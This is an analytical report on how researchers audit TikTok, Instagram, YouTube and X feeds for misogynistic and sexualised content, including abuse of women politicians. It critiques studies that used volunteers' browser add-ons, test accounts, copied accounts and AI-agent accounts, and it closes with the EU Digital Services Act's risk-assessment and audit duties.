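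The study still matters for women in politics because the same kind of matching could bring up a politician's own campaign videos when someone searches for her name together with a sexual insult. That person would arrive on her page already hostile. Like the hashtag audit, the study did not examine TikTok's main feed, which other researchers have recorded with test accounts.

### 9,000 comments on candidates' videos

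For the comment study in *Crushing Comments* (2025), Matlach, Drath and colleagues identified 102 leading candidates, 45 women and 57 men, from France, Germany and Hungary who had posted on TikTok in the month before the election. They collected 326,826 comments from 1,448 videos and randomly sampled 3,000 in each language. Two annotators per language marked a comment as harmful if it was derogatory, discriminatory, defamatory or hateful.

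Of the comments under women's videos, 24.5% were harmful, compared with 13.6% under men's. ISD describes this as women receiving over 80% more harmful comments, but the 80% compares proportions, not totals. If the men's videos had drawn twice as many comments as the women's, the men would have received slightly more harmful comments in total.

Women were the targets of 94% of the harmful comments about appearance and 75% of those about ability. In France and Hungary, around 15% of the harmful comments under men's videos attacked women candidates instead of the men who posted them. But women and men received similar amounts of outright hate speech in France and Germany, while in Hungary women received nearly three times as much. Greens and other left-leaning candidates attracted more defamation, and the 80% figure does not adjust for party or fame.

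The researchers collected the comments in mid-July, more than a month after the election, so TikTok could already have deleted some of the worst. Matlach and Drath argue that the difference between women and men indicates a gendered bias in how well TikTok detects harmful comments, but the same gap would appear if TikTok removed abuse equally well for both and people wrote more of it to women.

TikTok also decides which comments viewers see first, and an audit could examine that ranking. A random sample of comments, however, gives an insult at the top of the list the same weight as one that nobody scrolled down far enough to read.

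## Undressed pictures in Instagram feeds: the AlgorithmWatch study

In 2020 the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch tested whether Instagram favoured pictures of bare skin. It recorded what a group of creators posted and compared this with what appeared in their followers' feeds.

Some creators already suspected that Instagram favored undressed pictures. Kayser-Bril's *Undress or fail* describes a food entrepreneur with 53,000 followers who felt that few of them saw her pictures unless she posed in swimwear. Her followers may have liked those pictures more, but Instagram had dropped its time-ordered feed in 2016, so a picture could also get few likes because the ranking had shown it to few people.

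### Twenty-six volunteers and 37 creators

AlgorithmWatch and the European Data Journalism Network asked 26 volunteers to install a browser add-on and follow some of 37 chosen creators, 14 of them men. The creators came from 12 countries and used Instagram for work, mostly in food, travel, fitness, fashion or beauty. At regular intervals the add-on opened each volunteer's Instagram homepage and noted which posts were at the top. Between February and May 2020 the creators published 1,737 posts containing 2,400 photos.

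Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition program, labelled the photos. Posts with women in bikinis or underwear, or with bare-chested men, made up 21% of the posts the creators published and 30% of the creators' posts that the volunteers saw. Posts showing undressed women were 54% more likely to appear in the feeds than expected from their share of published posts, and posts showing bare-chested men were 28% more likely. Pictures of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely to appear than expected.

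The method note, Schacht's *Undress or fail* (2020), covers a slightly different set of data, with 41 creators and 1,831 posts, so its percentages differ a little. It gives enough detail to follow the calculation for women:

1. Of the 1,831 posts, 244 had a photo that the program labelled "bikini", "lingerie", "brassiere" or "undergarment". That is 13.3%.
2. The add-on recorded 2,924 sightings of the creators' posts. If every post had the same chance of appearing, about 390 of those sightings (13.3%) would have been of undressed women.
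3. It recorded 609, or 20.8%.
4. Dividing 20.8 by 13.3 gives 1.56, so these posts appeared 56% more often than expected.

The 56% figure compares posts showing undressed women with all posts, themselves included. The gap is 71% if they are compared only with the other posts. Posts showing undressed women averaged 2.5 sightings each, and the others averaged 1.46.

Schacht ran the same calculation for men, and again with Google's "racy" rating, which also covers sheer clothing and provocative poses:

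| Kind of picture | Share of posts | Share of sightings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in underwear or bikinis | 13.3% | 20.8% | 1.56 |
| Bare-chested men or bodybuilders | 7.0% | 9.5% | 1.35 |
| "Racy" pictures on women's accounts | 42.1% | 51.7% | 1.23 |
| "Racy" pictures on men's accounts | 26.5% | 36.6% | 1.38 |

The hypothesis was that showing skin would make women's pictures, but not men's, appear more often in feeds. Showing skin was associated with more appearances for both, and which sex had the larger increase depends on the measure.

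Random errors by the program would pull the ratio towards 1 rather than exaggerate the effect, because each post carries the same label in the list of posts and in the feeds. The significance test overstates the evidence, however, because it treats every sighting as independent, when the volunteers saw only 549 different posts, each nearly six times on average. If each post is counted once, as a rough correction, the result for women is still well beyond chance, but the result for men is borderline.

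### Posts as the baseline

This ratio resembles the amplification ratio, but its baseline is the supply of posts rather than a second feed. That suited Instagram, where volunteers had no time-ordered feed to switch to. The researchers couldn't rebuild one either, because the add-on deleted data about other people's posts as soon as that data reached the server.

The two baselines can produce different ratios. Suppose a creator posts a food picture at noon, when many accounts are posting, and newer posts push it out of the top twelve within two hours. She posts a swimwear picture at 11 p.m., and it stays there for six hours. If the add-on checks every hour, it records two sightings of the food picture and six of the swimwear picture. Swimwear is then half of the posts but three-quarters of the sightings, a ratio of 1.5, even though the feed is in time order. A time-ordered comparison feed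 would show the same imbalance, so the ratio would be 1.

Schacht acknowledges that the chance of seeing a post depended on when creators posted and when the add-on ran. For a fairer baseline, the researchers could have listed, for each visit, the newest posts by creators the volunteer followed and compared them with the posts Instagram showed.

Pooling the volunteers' data creates another problem. Each volunteer followed only about three of the creators, and a few volunteers supplied a large share of the data. If those few followed fitness models, the pooled data would be full of swimwear pictures whatever Instagram did. Schacht repeated the calculation for each volunteer with more than 30 recorded visits, using only posts by the creators that person followed. Most showed the same pattern, but about a third did not. This is the study's best evidence because it removes the effect of who followed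 whom, but it comes from at most 26 people.

### Facebook's reply

Facebook (now Meta), Instagram's owner, did not answer Kayser-Bril's questions but sent a statement calling the research flawed in a number of ways. It said Instagram ranks posts based on the content and accounts a person has shown interest in, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear".

The company's statement named no specific flaw in the study, though it could have fairly criticized the sample, which was tiny and self-selected. Its point about swimwear doesn't settle much either, because a system that predicts likes can push swimwear up the feed without any rule that mentions it, if people tend to like such pictures. Kayser-Bril also points to a Facebook patent published in 2015, which describes scoring a new picture by its likely engagement and lists the "state of undress" of the people in it as one possible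 input. The patent shows that engineers had considered this input, but Instagram may not have used it.

A better defence is that the volunteers may have liked swimwear pictures before the study and the feed was giving them more of what they had chosen. That could explain why the pattern was missing for about a third of them. It is less convincing for the others, unless most of this small group shared the same taste.

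The study also did not separate a preference for undress from a preference for people, a weakness that neither side raised. Undressed pictures have people in them, while the other pictures included plates of food and landscapes. Suppose that out of 100 posts, 20 show people in bikinis, 40 show clothed people and 40 show food or scenery. A system that ignores clothing but shows each food or scenery post only 30% as often as a picture of a person would give bikinis 28% of sightings, 1.39 times their share of posts. Food and scenery would appear 58% less often than expected, close to what AlgorithmWatch found. Comparing undressed people with clothed people would have tested this, but neither the article nor the method note makes that comparison. When AlgorithmWatch studied Dutch politicians' posts before the March 2021 election, it found that Instagram favoured pictures of faces over pictures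 of text, which makes a general preference for people more plausible.

The volunteers' feeds over-represented undressed pictures. It is less certain that Instagram's ranking caused this, and even less certain that the ranking favored those pictures because they showed bare skin.

### The end of the monitoring project

AlgorithmWatch kept the add-on running, and about 1,500 volunteers installed it over 14 months. In March 2021 Facebook repeated that it had found problems with the method, again without listing them. In early May it asked for a meeting. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said the project broke its terms of service, which ban automated data collection, and that the company would have to move to "more formal engagement" if the group didn't resolve the matter.

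Facebook also argued that the project breached the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because the add-on collected pictures by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data on arrival, and that anyone could check this in the published code. On 13 July it closed the project and deleted the data it had collected, though its media partners kept anonymised copies. It explained that a group of its size could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them," and said the company had looked for ways to continue the project without violating users' privacy.

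No court ruled on whether volunteers may share what their own feeds show them. The prospect of a lawsuit was enough to stop the project, so even a good legal argument would have given AlgorithmWatch little practical protection. The DSA has since given some researchers a legal route to platform data, but the group had none in 2021. Meßmer and Degeling note that people who donate data may be breaking a platform's terms and could lose their accounts, but AlgorithmWatch had designed its add-on so that Facebook could not identify the volunteers.

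The timing damaged the research most. Hundreds of volunteers had been following German politicians since April for a study with the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, but the data stop on 13 July, nearly eleven weeks before the general election on 26 September. An audit of abuse against candidates that ended then would have missed the last weeks of the campaign.

The newspaper still found that posts by politicians of the far-right AfD appeared much higher in volunteers' feeds than those of other parties. AlgorithmWatch's *Instagram algorithm* warns that this doesn't prove that Instagram favoured the party, because its politicians might have posted more faces and less text. Similarly, if a woman politician's photographs rank above a man's policy graphics, the reason may be the format rather than her sex.

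### Data donation since then

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 test. Newer studies mostly avoid add-ons. Instead, they ask volunteers to request their own data from the company, as the GDPR allows, and share the file with the researchers. The company can't easily forbid this in its terms of service, but it decides what the file contains.

Missing feed data has been a serious obstacle on Instagram. *What the Tech Giants don't want you to know* (2025), a study by Analysis & Numbers for Denmark's digital ministry, collected 272 files from 219 mostly young people, including 104 files from Instagram. The Instagram files listed messages and likes but not the posts users had been shown, so the researchers could not analyse the feed. Teenagers have been willing to donate Instagram data, and 78.9% did so in *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, a trial with 358 participants.

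TikTok's files do include a viewing history. The Danish study's 97 TikTok donors supplied about 13 million views, nearly 50 times the number of posts that Gauthier and colleagues captured from X's ranked feed. At the hypothetical rate of 60 fakes per million views, the histories would contain almost 800 views of fakes. These would be hard to find, because TikTok's research interface gave details of only 20,000 videos a day and the donors had watched 5.3 million different ones. The researchers resorted to automated accounts and retrieved details of about a million. A fake that TikTok had deleted would leave at most a dead link, so an auditor would need a list of known fakes and their addresses to match against the histories.

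The Danish researchers also viewed 1,000 randomly chosen videos from each platform and judged 2% of the TikTok videos and 1.8% of the YouTube videos to be potentially harmful. Sexualised content was a small theme among the 14 they used.

In the UK, Revealing Reality's *Infinite Scroll* examined TikTok histories donated by seven children. In January 2026, TikTok showed several 14- and 15-year-olds sexualised videos, some of which mimicked pornography. Direct observation would probably have missed many of these videos, because children tend to swipe past them when someone is watching, according to Revealing Reality's *The OnlyFans funnel on social media*. *Infinite Scroll* measured only exposure and had no comparison feed.

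A third study measured only what people posted. In *Adolescents’ sexualized self-presentations on social media*, 367 teenagers in Belgium, France and Slovenia donated their own recent posts. Almost four in ten had posted something sexualised, and girls' posts showed three times as much of it as boys'. The teenagers didn't think these posts got more likes than usual. That doesn't fit well with the complaint that Instagram rewards undressing, although the teenagers weren't trying to make a living on Instagram. Calculating AlgorithmWatch's ratio requires data on both the posts people make and the posts feeds show, and none of these newer studies has both.

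Meta can measure exposure on Instagram. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal study of posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged body types or touched on disordered eating. The Express Tribune's *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* reports that such posts made up 10.5% of the content seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and 3.3% of the content seen by other teenagers. The difference could come from ranking, what the teenagers looked for, or both.

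### From creators' own pictures to fakes

If Instagram's ranking did favour bikini pictures, it would probably have favoured a convincing fake of a minister in a bikini too, because image-recognition software would label both the same way. The 2020 result is therefore most relevant to fakes like Grok's bikini pictures. It is of little use for studying explicit fakes, because Instagram bans nudity and the main question there is how quickly the company removes them.

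The creators also chose to post pictures of themselves, on accounts that the volunteers followed. Fakes usually come from strangers' accounts, and their makers may delete them or move on. An auditor could easily list everything 37 creators posted, but has no such list for fakes and will tend to find the ones that spread. Suppose people post 200 fakes and the auditor finds only 20, which have 90% of the views. The auditor will get the fakes' share of views nearly right but put their share of posts at a tenth of its true value, so the ratio of the two shares will come out nine times too high.

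Instagram has also changed: it introduced Reels, its short-video feed, in 2020, and in 2021 it said that it ranked political content lower there. Its definition of "political" was vague, so it is unclear whether it would cover a sexual fake of a candidate. The add-on recorded only posts from accounts that volunteers had agreed to follow, so it would miss posts Instagram suggested from other accounts. Such suggestions matter because they can lead users to misogynistic content they did not search for. De Juliis (2026), in *A un ragazzo bastano 9 minuti per trovare il primo video sessista*, reports a test by ActionAid Italy in which a new male profile searched for football, video games and finance and liked some of the results. The first openly misogynistic video appeared after 9 minutes and 45 seconds and was the 122nd shown.

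## Test accounts shown misogynistic videos on TikTok and YouTube

A new profile created by ActionAid Italy reached an openly misogynistic video in under ten minutes. Researchers in Dublin and London had run similar tests in 2024, with more accounts and much longer viewing. They studied what teenage boys see rather than abuse of politicians, but test accounts are among the cheapest ways for outsiders to examine a feed, and the objections to the Dublin and London results would apply equally to an audit of synthetic harassment.

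### Ten phones in Dublin

*Recommending Toxicity* (Baker, Ging and Andreasen, 2024), a Dublin City University study, used ten accounts on ten blank phones, five on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts. On each platform, two accounts posed as boys of 16 and 18 who liked football, gaming and the gym. Two more, of the same ages, sought out content from the manosphere, a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist communities. The fifth was a control that did not seek out any particular content.

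The researchers followed the same rules on every phone except the controls:

1. They scrolled through 50 recommended videos, giving each a few seconds.
2. If a video was manosphere, anti-feminist, racist or anti-LGBTQ material, they watched it and liked it.
3. After each round of 50, they typed in a search term, then watched and liked the first five results. The ordinary boys' terms included "football", "hot girls" and "men's mental health". The others' included "feminist owned" and the name of Andrew Tate, the best-known manosphere influencer.
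4. They stopped after eight rounds, or 400 videos.

The researchers then sorted the videos by hand. The "toxic" label covered manosphere content (misogyny, anti-feminism and "alpha masculinity"), reactionary right-wing content and conspiracy theories.

| Account | First manosphere video | Toxic, last 50 videos | Misogynistic or anti-feminist, last 50 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 16, ordinary interests | 8 min 49 s | 88% | 6% |
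| TikTok, 18, ordinary interests | 14 min 45 s | 64% | 6% |
| TikTok, 16, manosphere | 10 min 6 s | 58% | 10% |
| TikTok, 18, manosphere | 25 min 4 s | 76% | 54% |
| YouTube, 16, ordinary interests | 17 min 27 s | 60% | 28% |
| YouTube, 18, ordinary interests | 2 min 1 s | 72% | 14% |
| YouTube, 16, manosphere | 8 min 10 s | 88% | 70% |
| YouTube, 18, manosphere | 1 min 54 s | 78% | 48% |

The times in the first column are the study's best evidence, at least for the accounts posing as ordinary boys, because those accounts had done little to invite such videos. On TikTok they were shown manosphere content sooner, on average, than the accounts that searched for it. Two of the YouTube accounts were shown it before anyone had typed a search. But each time comes from a single account. The two ordinary YouTube accounts followed the same script and were first shown such content after 2 minutes and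 17 minutes, and it is unclear whether age or chance explains the difference.

Baker and colleagues report that the toxic share in the last round was 76% on TikTok and 78% on YouTube. These figures come from one account on each platform, set up as an 18-year-old looking for manosphere content. The averages in the study's tables are 72% for TikTok and 74.5% for YouTube.

The breadth of the "toxic" category matters more than this slip, because its alpha masculinity content includes motivational clips about discipline and dominance, which may be unpleasant without attacking women. Averaged across the accounts in the table, misogynistic or anti-feminist videos made up 19% of the last 50 videos on TikTok and 40% on YouTube. By that point, the TikTok account with the highest toxic share was mostly getting right-wing punditry.

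The later shares also depend heavily on the viewing rules. The researchers liked every anti-feminist or racist video, even on the phones of the boys with ordinary interests, and watched everything else in the feed for a few seconds. They otherwise liked only search results. A boy who loved football would have liked some football videos in his feed, giving TikTok mixed evidence about his interests. The search terms probably had an effect too. On YouTube, the toxic share for the 16-year-old with ordinary interests rose from 8% to 76% in the round after the search for "hot girls".

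The two controls could have shown how much of this material reaches a passive viewer, but the tables of shares leave them out.

Tate appeared 582 times in the YouTube recommendations, although his own accounts were inactive at the time. Most of the influencer clips were reposts by ordinary users and small accounts. If a platform deletes the account that first posted a fake of a politician, most of the copies may likewise stay in circulation.

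### Five days in London

Regehr and colleagues, at University College London and the University of Kent, published *Safer Scrolling* in the same year. They interviewed young people, used the interviews to describe several types of teenage boy, and set up a TikTok account for each type, with interests such as loneliness or self-improvement. They watched more than 1,000 recommended videos. Over five days, the share of misogynistic videos rose from 13% to 56%. Their definition of misogyny was broad and included objectifying women.

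Both studies compared a feed with what the same feed had shown earlier, so neither had the comparison feed that an amplification ratio needs. The rise from 13% to 56% is good evidence that TikTok responded to what the accounts watched. But the ranking system had also selected the videos behind the initial 13%, so the rise doesn't show how much misogyny an unranked feed would have contained.

The charity Plan International UK used a stricter viewing rule. It created TikTok accounts for fictional 13- to 16-year-olds and scrolled for up to 20 minutes a day over five days. The accounts engaged only with videos that matched each child's interests, such as football or dance, and never with harmful content. The charity reports that accounts posing as boys still received misogynistic narratives, alongside videos glorifying wealth and physical strength. Liking harmful videos can't explain these recommendations,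 though even a few seconds of viewing gives TikTok some information.

### The amplification paradox

In earlier research on YouTube, automated accounts that followed the site's recommendations were shown increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false videos. But records of what real people watched showed that they often reached extreme videos from other websites, and that long sessions driven by recommendations contained few such videos. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show how both findings could be true.

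1. The simulation has 600 users, arranged from far left to far right, and 600 videos on five political topics. There are 200 centrist videos but only 75 on each extreme. Every user attaches a value to every video, and few users place a high value on the extreme ones.
2. For each user, the system finds the ten people with the most similar viewing histories. It scores each unseen video by how many of the ten have watched it, and closer matches count for more.
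3. It offers 20 videos, and the user picks one. Each user does this about 60 times, favouring videos they value, which fills the system with viewing records.
4. A new user then arrives with a single video in their history and starts picking.

The score in step 2 is:

score = sum of (similarity × watched) / sum of similarities

Here "watched" is 1 if the similar user has seen the video and 0 if not. If there are only three similar users, with similarities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a video that the first and third had watched would score (0.5 + 0.2) / 1 = 0.7. YouTube's system is far more complicated, but it also learns from what similar people watch.

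Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the last step in two ways. In the first, the new user picked at random from the 20 videos, like a test account that accepts whatever it gets. A user who started with one far-right video saw the far-right share of recommendations rise from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. The share of extreme topics also rose for users who started elsewhere. In the second, the new user favoured videos they valued. Users who started in the centre then rarely saw extreme videos. On average, users watched fewer extreme videos than they would have by picking from the whole catalogue by value, without recommendations.

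An example with invented numbers shows why the rule for picking videos matters. Suppose a feed offers a boy 20 videos, two of them misogynistic, and he values each misogynistic video a tenth as much as each of the others. He picks a misogynistic one about 1% of the time (0.2 / 18.2), while an account that picks at random does so 10% of the time. After 60 choices, the random account has watched about six misogynistic videos and the boy probably one or none, so the system recommends more of them to the account and fewer to him. The audit accurately records what its account saw, but few real boys would have seen the same videos.

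The Dublin accounts went further than random picking by watching and liking every problematic video in the feed, as a boy would if he valued those videos above everything else. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' objection therefore applies to any claim that the Dublin shares describe boys in general, though the shares may still describe a boy with exactly those tastes quite well.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their simulation to an existence proof. It shows that a simple system could produce both findings, but it doesn't prove that YouTube reduces people's exposure to extreme videos, and they ran it with one set of numbers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, whose work on viewing records was part of the original puzzle, published more direct evidence in 2024. They gave bots the histories of real YouTube users. Some bots then watched what the user had actually watched next, while others followed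 YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules.

The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material on average than the people had, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations adjusted after about 30 videos. This design fixes the main fault of earlier bots by using a real person's choices as the comparison. However, it covers partisan politics on YouTube, and misogyny in short-video feeds could work differently because viewers choose less when a swipe starts the next video.

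### Viewers who do follow recommendations

An average can hide a minority who accept much of what the feed shows them. Baker and colleagues suggest that boys who are isolated, have been bullied or spend a lot of time online may be more susceptible to the manosphere. They quote a boy aged 16 or 17 who told the group Internet Matters that liking one video can change "your entire algorithm".

Suppose that of 10,000 boys, 9,800 see five misogynistic videos a day and 200 see 150. The average is only about eight, but the 200 boys, 2% of the total, account for 38% of the views. A test account that likes every such video is a poor model of the 9,800 and perhaps a fair model of the 200. To judge how much the account's results matter, an auditor would need to know how many people behave like it, which could be learned from data donation but not from test accounts.

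The simulation also gives each user fixed tastes, so it cannot represent a lonely boy coming to like misogynistic videos because the feed keeps offering them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues mention that other models could add changing tastes.

Their definition of amplification is a bigger problem for anyone studying abuse of politicians. Under it, a topic is amplified only if people watch more of it than their own preferences would lead them to. That makes sense when the possible harm is to viewers, who have less reason to object if they get what they wanted, but a fake sexual video harms the woman in it. If a system finds the 5,000 men who will most enjoy a fake of a minister and shows it to all of them, it may have amplified nothing by this definition, even though 5,000 more people have seen the video. An audit of synthetic harassment should compare views in two feeds without adjusting for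 viewers' preferences.

### More accounts, and copied accounts

The Dublin study used only one phone for each type of boy, so it could not separate real differences from chance. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) reported an audit with 160 accounts, half behaving like a stereotypical man and half like a stereotypical woman. Each account watched ten chosen videos and then followed YouTube's recommendations for 150 steps. The male-coded accounts mostly clicked on cars, sports and gaming, and the female-coded ones on how-to and style videos and personal blogs. Every account aimed a fifth of its clicks at news and politics.

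Tan and colleagues recorded 509,336 recommendations, of which 78,728 were political. Over the last 50 steps, political videos made up 17.2% of what the female-coded accounts saw and 13.4% of what the male-coded ones saw. The subjects differed more:

| Share of political videos | Male-coded accounts | Female-coded accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Law and crime | 17.8% | 9.4% |
| Defence | 24.5% | 17.3% |
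| Politically neutral | 63.3% | 70.9% |
| Left-leaning | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Right-leaning | 11.5% | 12.5% |

The large groups let Tan and colleagues measure how much accounts with the same script vary and check whether a gap is bigger than chance would produce. The gaps in the last two rows could be due to chance. Using a fixed mix of clicks also avoids the problem in the Dublin study of rewarding only one kind of video.

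However, the accounts were labeled "male" or "female" only by the categories they clicked on, so YouTube may have been responding to gaming fans and style fans, whatever their sex. Tan and colleagues also built a simulated recommender that reproduced the split, but they had programmed it to treat accounts with the same gender label as more alike, so some of the simulated split was assumed. The audit shows that two kinds of viewer get different political videos. It does not test whether YouTube treats women politicians differently from men, which would require comparing videos by their subject.

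Even 80 accounts that follow the same script soon have different histories, because each receives different videos. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to copy a TikTok account's history. They recorded the data the TikTok app sent to the company while one account watched videos, then sent altered copies on behalf of a new account. TikTok treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos. In a trial with cooking videos, the feeds of four copies were statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

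With copies, a researcher can change one action and see what follows. Kaplan and colleagues first trained accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting by watching 25 videos from a search and then every video on the topic in the next 200 in the feed. Betting videos made up 89 of those 200, against three for an account that skipped everything. In a further cooking test, they made copies of a trained account that behaved in different ways:

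- Copies that kept watching cooking videos found that 30.5% of their feed was about cooking.
- Copies that skipped them got 16%.
- Copies that marked them "Not Interested" got 4.75%, about the same as an untrained account.

Skipping therefore cut the topic by only about half. This matters for the dispute about real users because most people who dislike a video probably just swipe past it, and TikTok keeps the "Not Interested" button in a menu that many may never open. Topics could also return when copies that had skipped them over a span of 200 videos began watching them again. Cooking came back in all five runs and betting in two of five.

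To apply the same method to fakes, an auditor could make two copies of an account, have one watch a fake video of a minister to the end and the other swipe past it, and compare the next few hundred videos each is shown. The difference would show the effect of that one action. But the copies reproduce only what the original account watched in its feed, not its searches, and the method relies on undocumented parts of the app that TikTok can change at any time. Kaplan and colleagues also chose topics with many videos on TikTok, whereas if only three fakes of a minister exist, the feed can't recommend more.

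### Steering a feed on purpose

A person wrote the viewing rules in all these studies, and another rule might have reached the harmful material faster. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, designed a program to discover the rule for itself by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and repeats those that earn the most reward. The auditor names a topic and a mood, such as sad videos about mental health. After each video the program can skip, watch, like, bookmark or repost, and the next video determines its reward:

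reward = 1 − (distance from the target / √2)

Language models score each video from 0 to 1 on how closely it fits the topic and on how negative it is. If the target is 1 on both scales and a video scores 0.6 and 0.8, its distance from the target is √(0.4² + 0.2²), or about 0.45, and the reward is about 0.68. Over thousands of videos, the program should learn which actions move the feed towards the target fastest.

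Le and colleagues did not run this version on TikTok because 1,000 videos at 30 seconds each take more than eight hours, and TikTok blocked accounts that it suspected of being bots or that watched too much. Instead, they tested a fixed rule in which the program liked any video that the models judged to match and skipped the rest, until it had liked at least four of the last ten. It then skipped 50 more to see whether the feed kept showing matching videos. Each of the eight experiments covered about 150 videos.

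The account that liked videos about pets saw three times as many of them as an untrained account, and the account that liked sad videos about mental health saw two to three times as many of those. Liking sad videos regardless of subject made no clear difference. Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok personalises by topic more than by mood. If that is also true of ridicule, a man who likes cruel videos about a minister might see more videos of every kind about her, including her own.

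A learned rule would replace the arbitrary choice of which videos to like and skip, but it would also make an audit less typical of ordinary users, because the program searches for the quickest route to the harmful material. Such an audit suits a regulator who wants to know how bad a feed can get for a determined or vulnerable user, but it would not show how many people reach that material. The models also scored each video from its written description and speech, so a silent fake with a bland caption would have scored close to zero.

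### Checking that the feed has learned

A test account may not acquire the profile that researchers intend. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) first had accounts passively watch large numbers of left- or right-leaning election videos, but the accounts' feeds showed no meaningful political slant afterwards. The researchers then had 20 accounts search for partisan channels by name and watch 50 of their videos a day for three days. When they checked each account's feed before continuing, 17 of the 20 had the intended leaning.

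This check takes less effort than most safeguards. Without it, Yan and Wu would have counted three accounts as partisan when TikTok was not treating them that way, and any difference between the groups would have looked smaller than it was. An auditor who reports that "misogynistic" accounts see no more fakes than others should first show that TikTok is treating those accounts as misogynistic.

Yan and Wu then compared the comments that left- and right-leaning accounts saw under 65 politically neutral election videos. The two groups saw almost the same comments, but the order differed considerably on a quarter of the videos. ISD's study of comments under candidates' videos counted the abuse but did not record how high on the page it appeared. Yan and Wu's method could record that, and could show whether a woman's supporters and opponents see the same insults first.

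### AI agents that run accounts

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the script with a language model. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. The accounts represented 14 fictional Americans, whose ages, home towns and politics came from census and survey data. For each post, the researchers prompted GPT-4o with a description of the character and had it choose whether to like the post, follow the author, read the replies or move on.

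The design deals with two faults of scripted accounts. The agents react to the content of posts, so their behaviour varies as a person's might, and Morosini and colleagues could change the profile information X had about an account without changing how the account behaved. Eighty accounts played each character. Twenty kept the character's original profile, and the other groups of 20 each had a different age, gender or location. Since the character description stayed the same, any consistent difference between the groups' feeds came from X's response to the profile. Averaged over all the characters, these changes had almost no effect. They did affect the feeds of particular characters, but in different directions.

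Each account also spent half its sessions in X's For You feed and half in the Following feed, for comparison. The ranked For You feed showed higher shares of toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts. Ranking did not increase the share of left-leaning posts overall, and it reduced their share for right-leaning characters. These results fit the earlier studies of Twitter and X. The audit recorded more than 200,000 showings of posts in under a month without recruiting anybody.

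The agents also have limitations. They chose whom to follow from X's suggested accounts, so X's recommendations influenced the comparison feed, as they had in the earlier experiments. The researchers told the agents to act on at least one post in five, more often than many real users do. A model trained to be polite may imitate a harasser poorly by declining to like a degrading post that the real man would have shared. The audit also predates the Grok-based ranking system that X released in January 2026, so its figures apply to an older feed.

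### What the accounts recorded about politicians

None of these audits measured sexualised or AI-made content about politicians. The Dublin audit sorted videos by their message and did not separately count attacks on named women. Tan and colleagues extracted people's names from video titles to see which politicians were prominent, not who was abused. Morosini and colleagues came closest because they labelled posts as toxic and as political, so they could count posts that were both. But their toxicity software read only text, so it would have missed a fake sexual image of a senator with a harmless caption. Their audit, like the other outside experiments on X, was also too small to catch more than a few fakes.

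With little extra work, the existing data could still answer the broader question of whether an account that likes anti-feminist videos gets more ridicule of women in office than one that doesn't. Baker and colleagues recorded more than 29 hours of their phones' screens, and Tan and colleagues have the titles of tens of thousands of political recommendations. A researcher could search the recordings and titles for women politicians, note how each video treats them, and do the same for equally prominent men. This would not find many deepfakes.

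## The EU's Digital Services Act: risk reports, audits and data access

Test accounts and volunteers have captured too few fakes of politicians to show how far feeds spread them, and the companies that could do the calculation have little reason to publish it. In the EU, the DSA gives regulators some power to demand an answer. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the law's strictest rules cover services that at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates and supervises these services. X, TikTok, Instagram and Google's search engine are on the list, and in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. National authorities supervise smaller services, which have fewer duties. The small specialist deepfake sites that Agora searched are in this second group, if a European authority can reach their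 owners.

### How the duties fit together

Article 34 requires each designated company to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" of its service, meaning risks to society as well as to individual users. It lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

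A sexual deepfake of a woman standing for parliament could fall under all four categories of systemic risk in Article 34. The company must also examine how its recommender systems affect these risks. The article mentions the "amplification and potentially rapid and wide dissemination" of illegal content and of material that breaks the company's own rules. EU law therefore already requires platforms to consider whether ranking spreads this kind of abuse, but it doesn't require them to calculate a ratio or any other specific metric.

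Whether a fake is illegal depends on laws other than the DSA. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish manipulated images that appear to show someone in sexually explicit activities without their consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside that definition. X would still have to assess their risks, because Article 34 covers negative effects on gender-based violence whether or not the images are illegal.

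Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has identified. These measures can include changing the recommender system. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the two articles as relying on "self-incrimination" because the company explains why its service is dangerous and what it is doing about it, and the Commission decides whether that is enough.

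Under Article 37, an independent firm audits the company every year at the company's expense. For each duty, the auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company then has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, and it must publish both the audit and its response.

Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't profile the user. This guarantees outside auditors a comparison feed, but the company decides what that feed contains. TikTok's version shows widely popular videos, while X has a feed of followed accounts. In the invented figures used earlier to explain the amplification ratio, the same ranked feed had a ratio of 3.0 against followed accounts in time order and 0.8 against the country's most popular posts. A company can therefore influence an audit's result through its choice of unprofiled feed.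 X's Following feed may not meet the Article 38 requirement if Grok has been ordering it by each user's past behaviour since November 2025.

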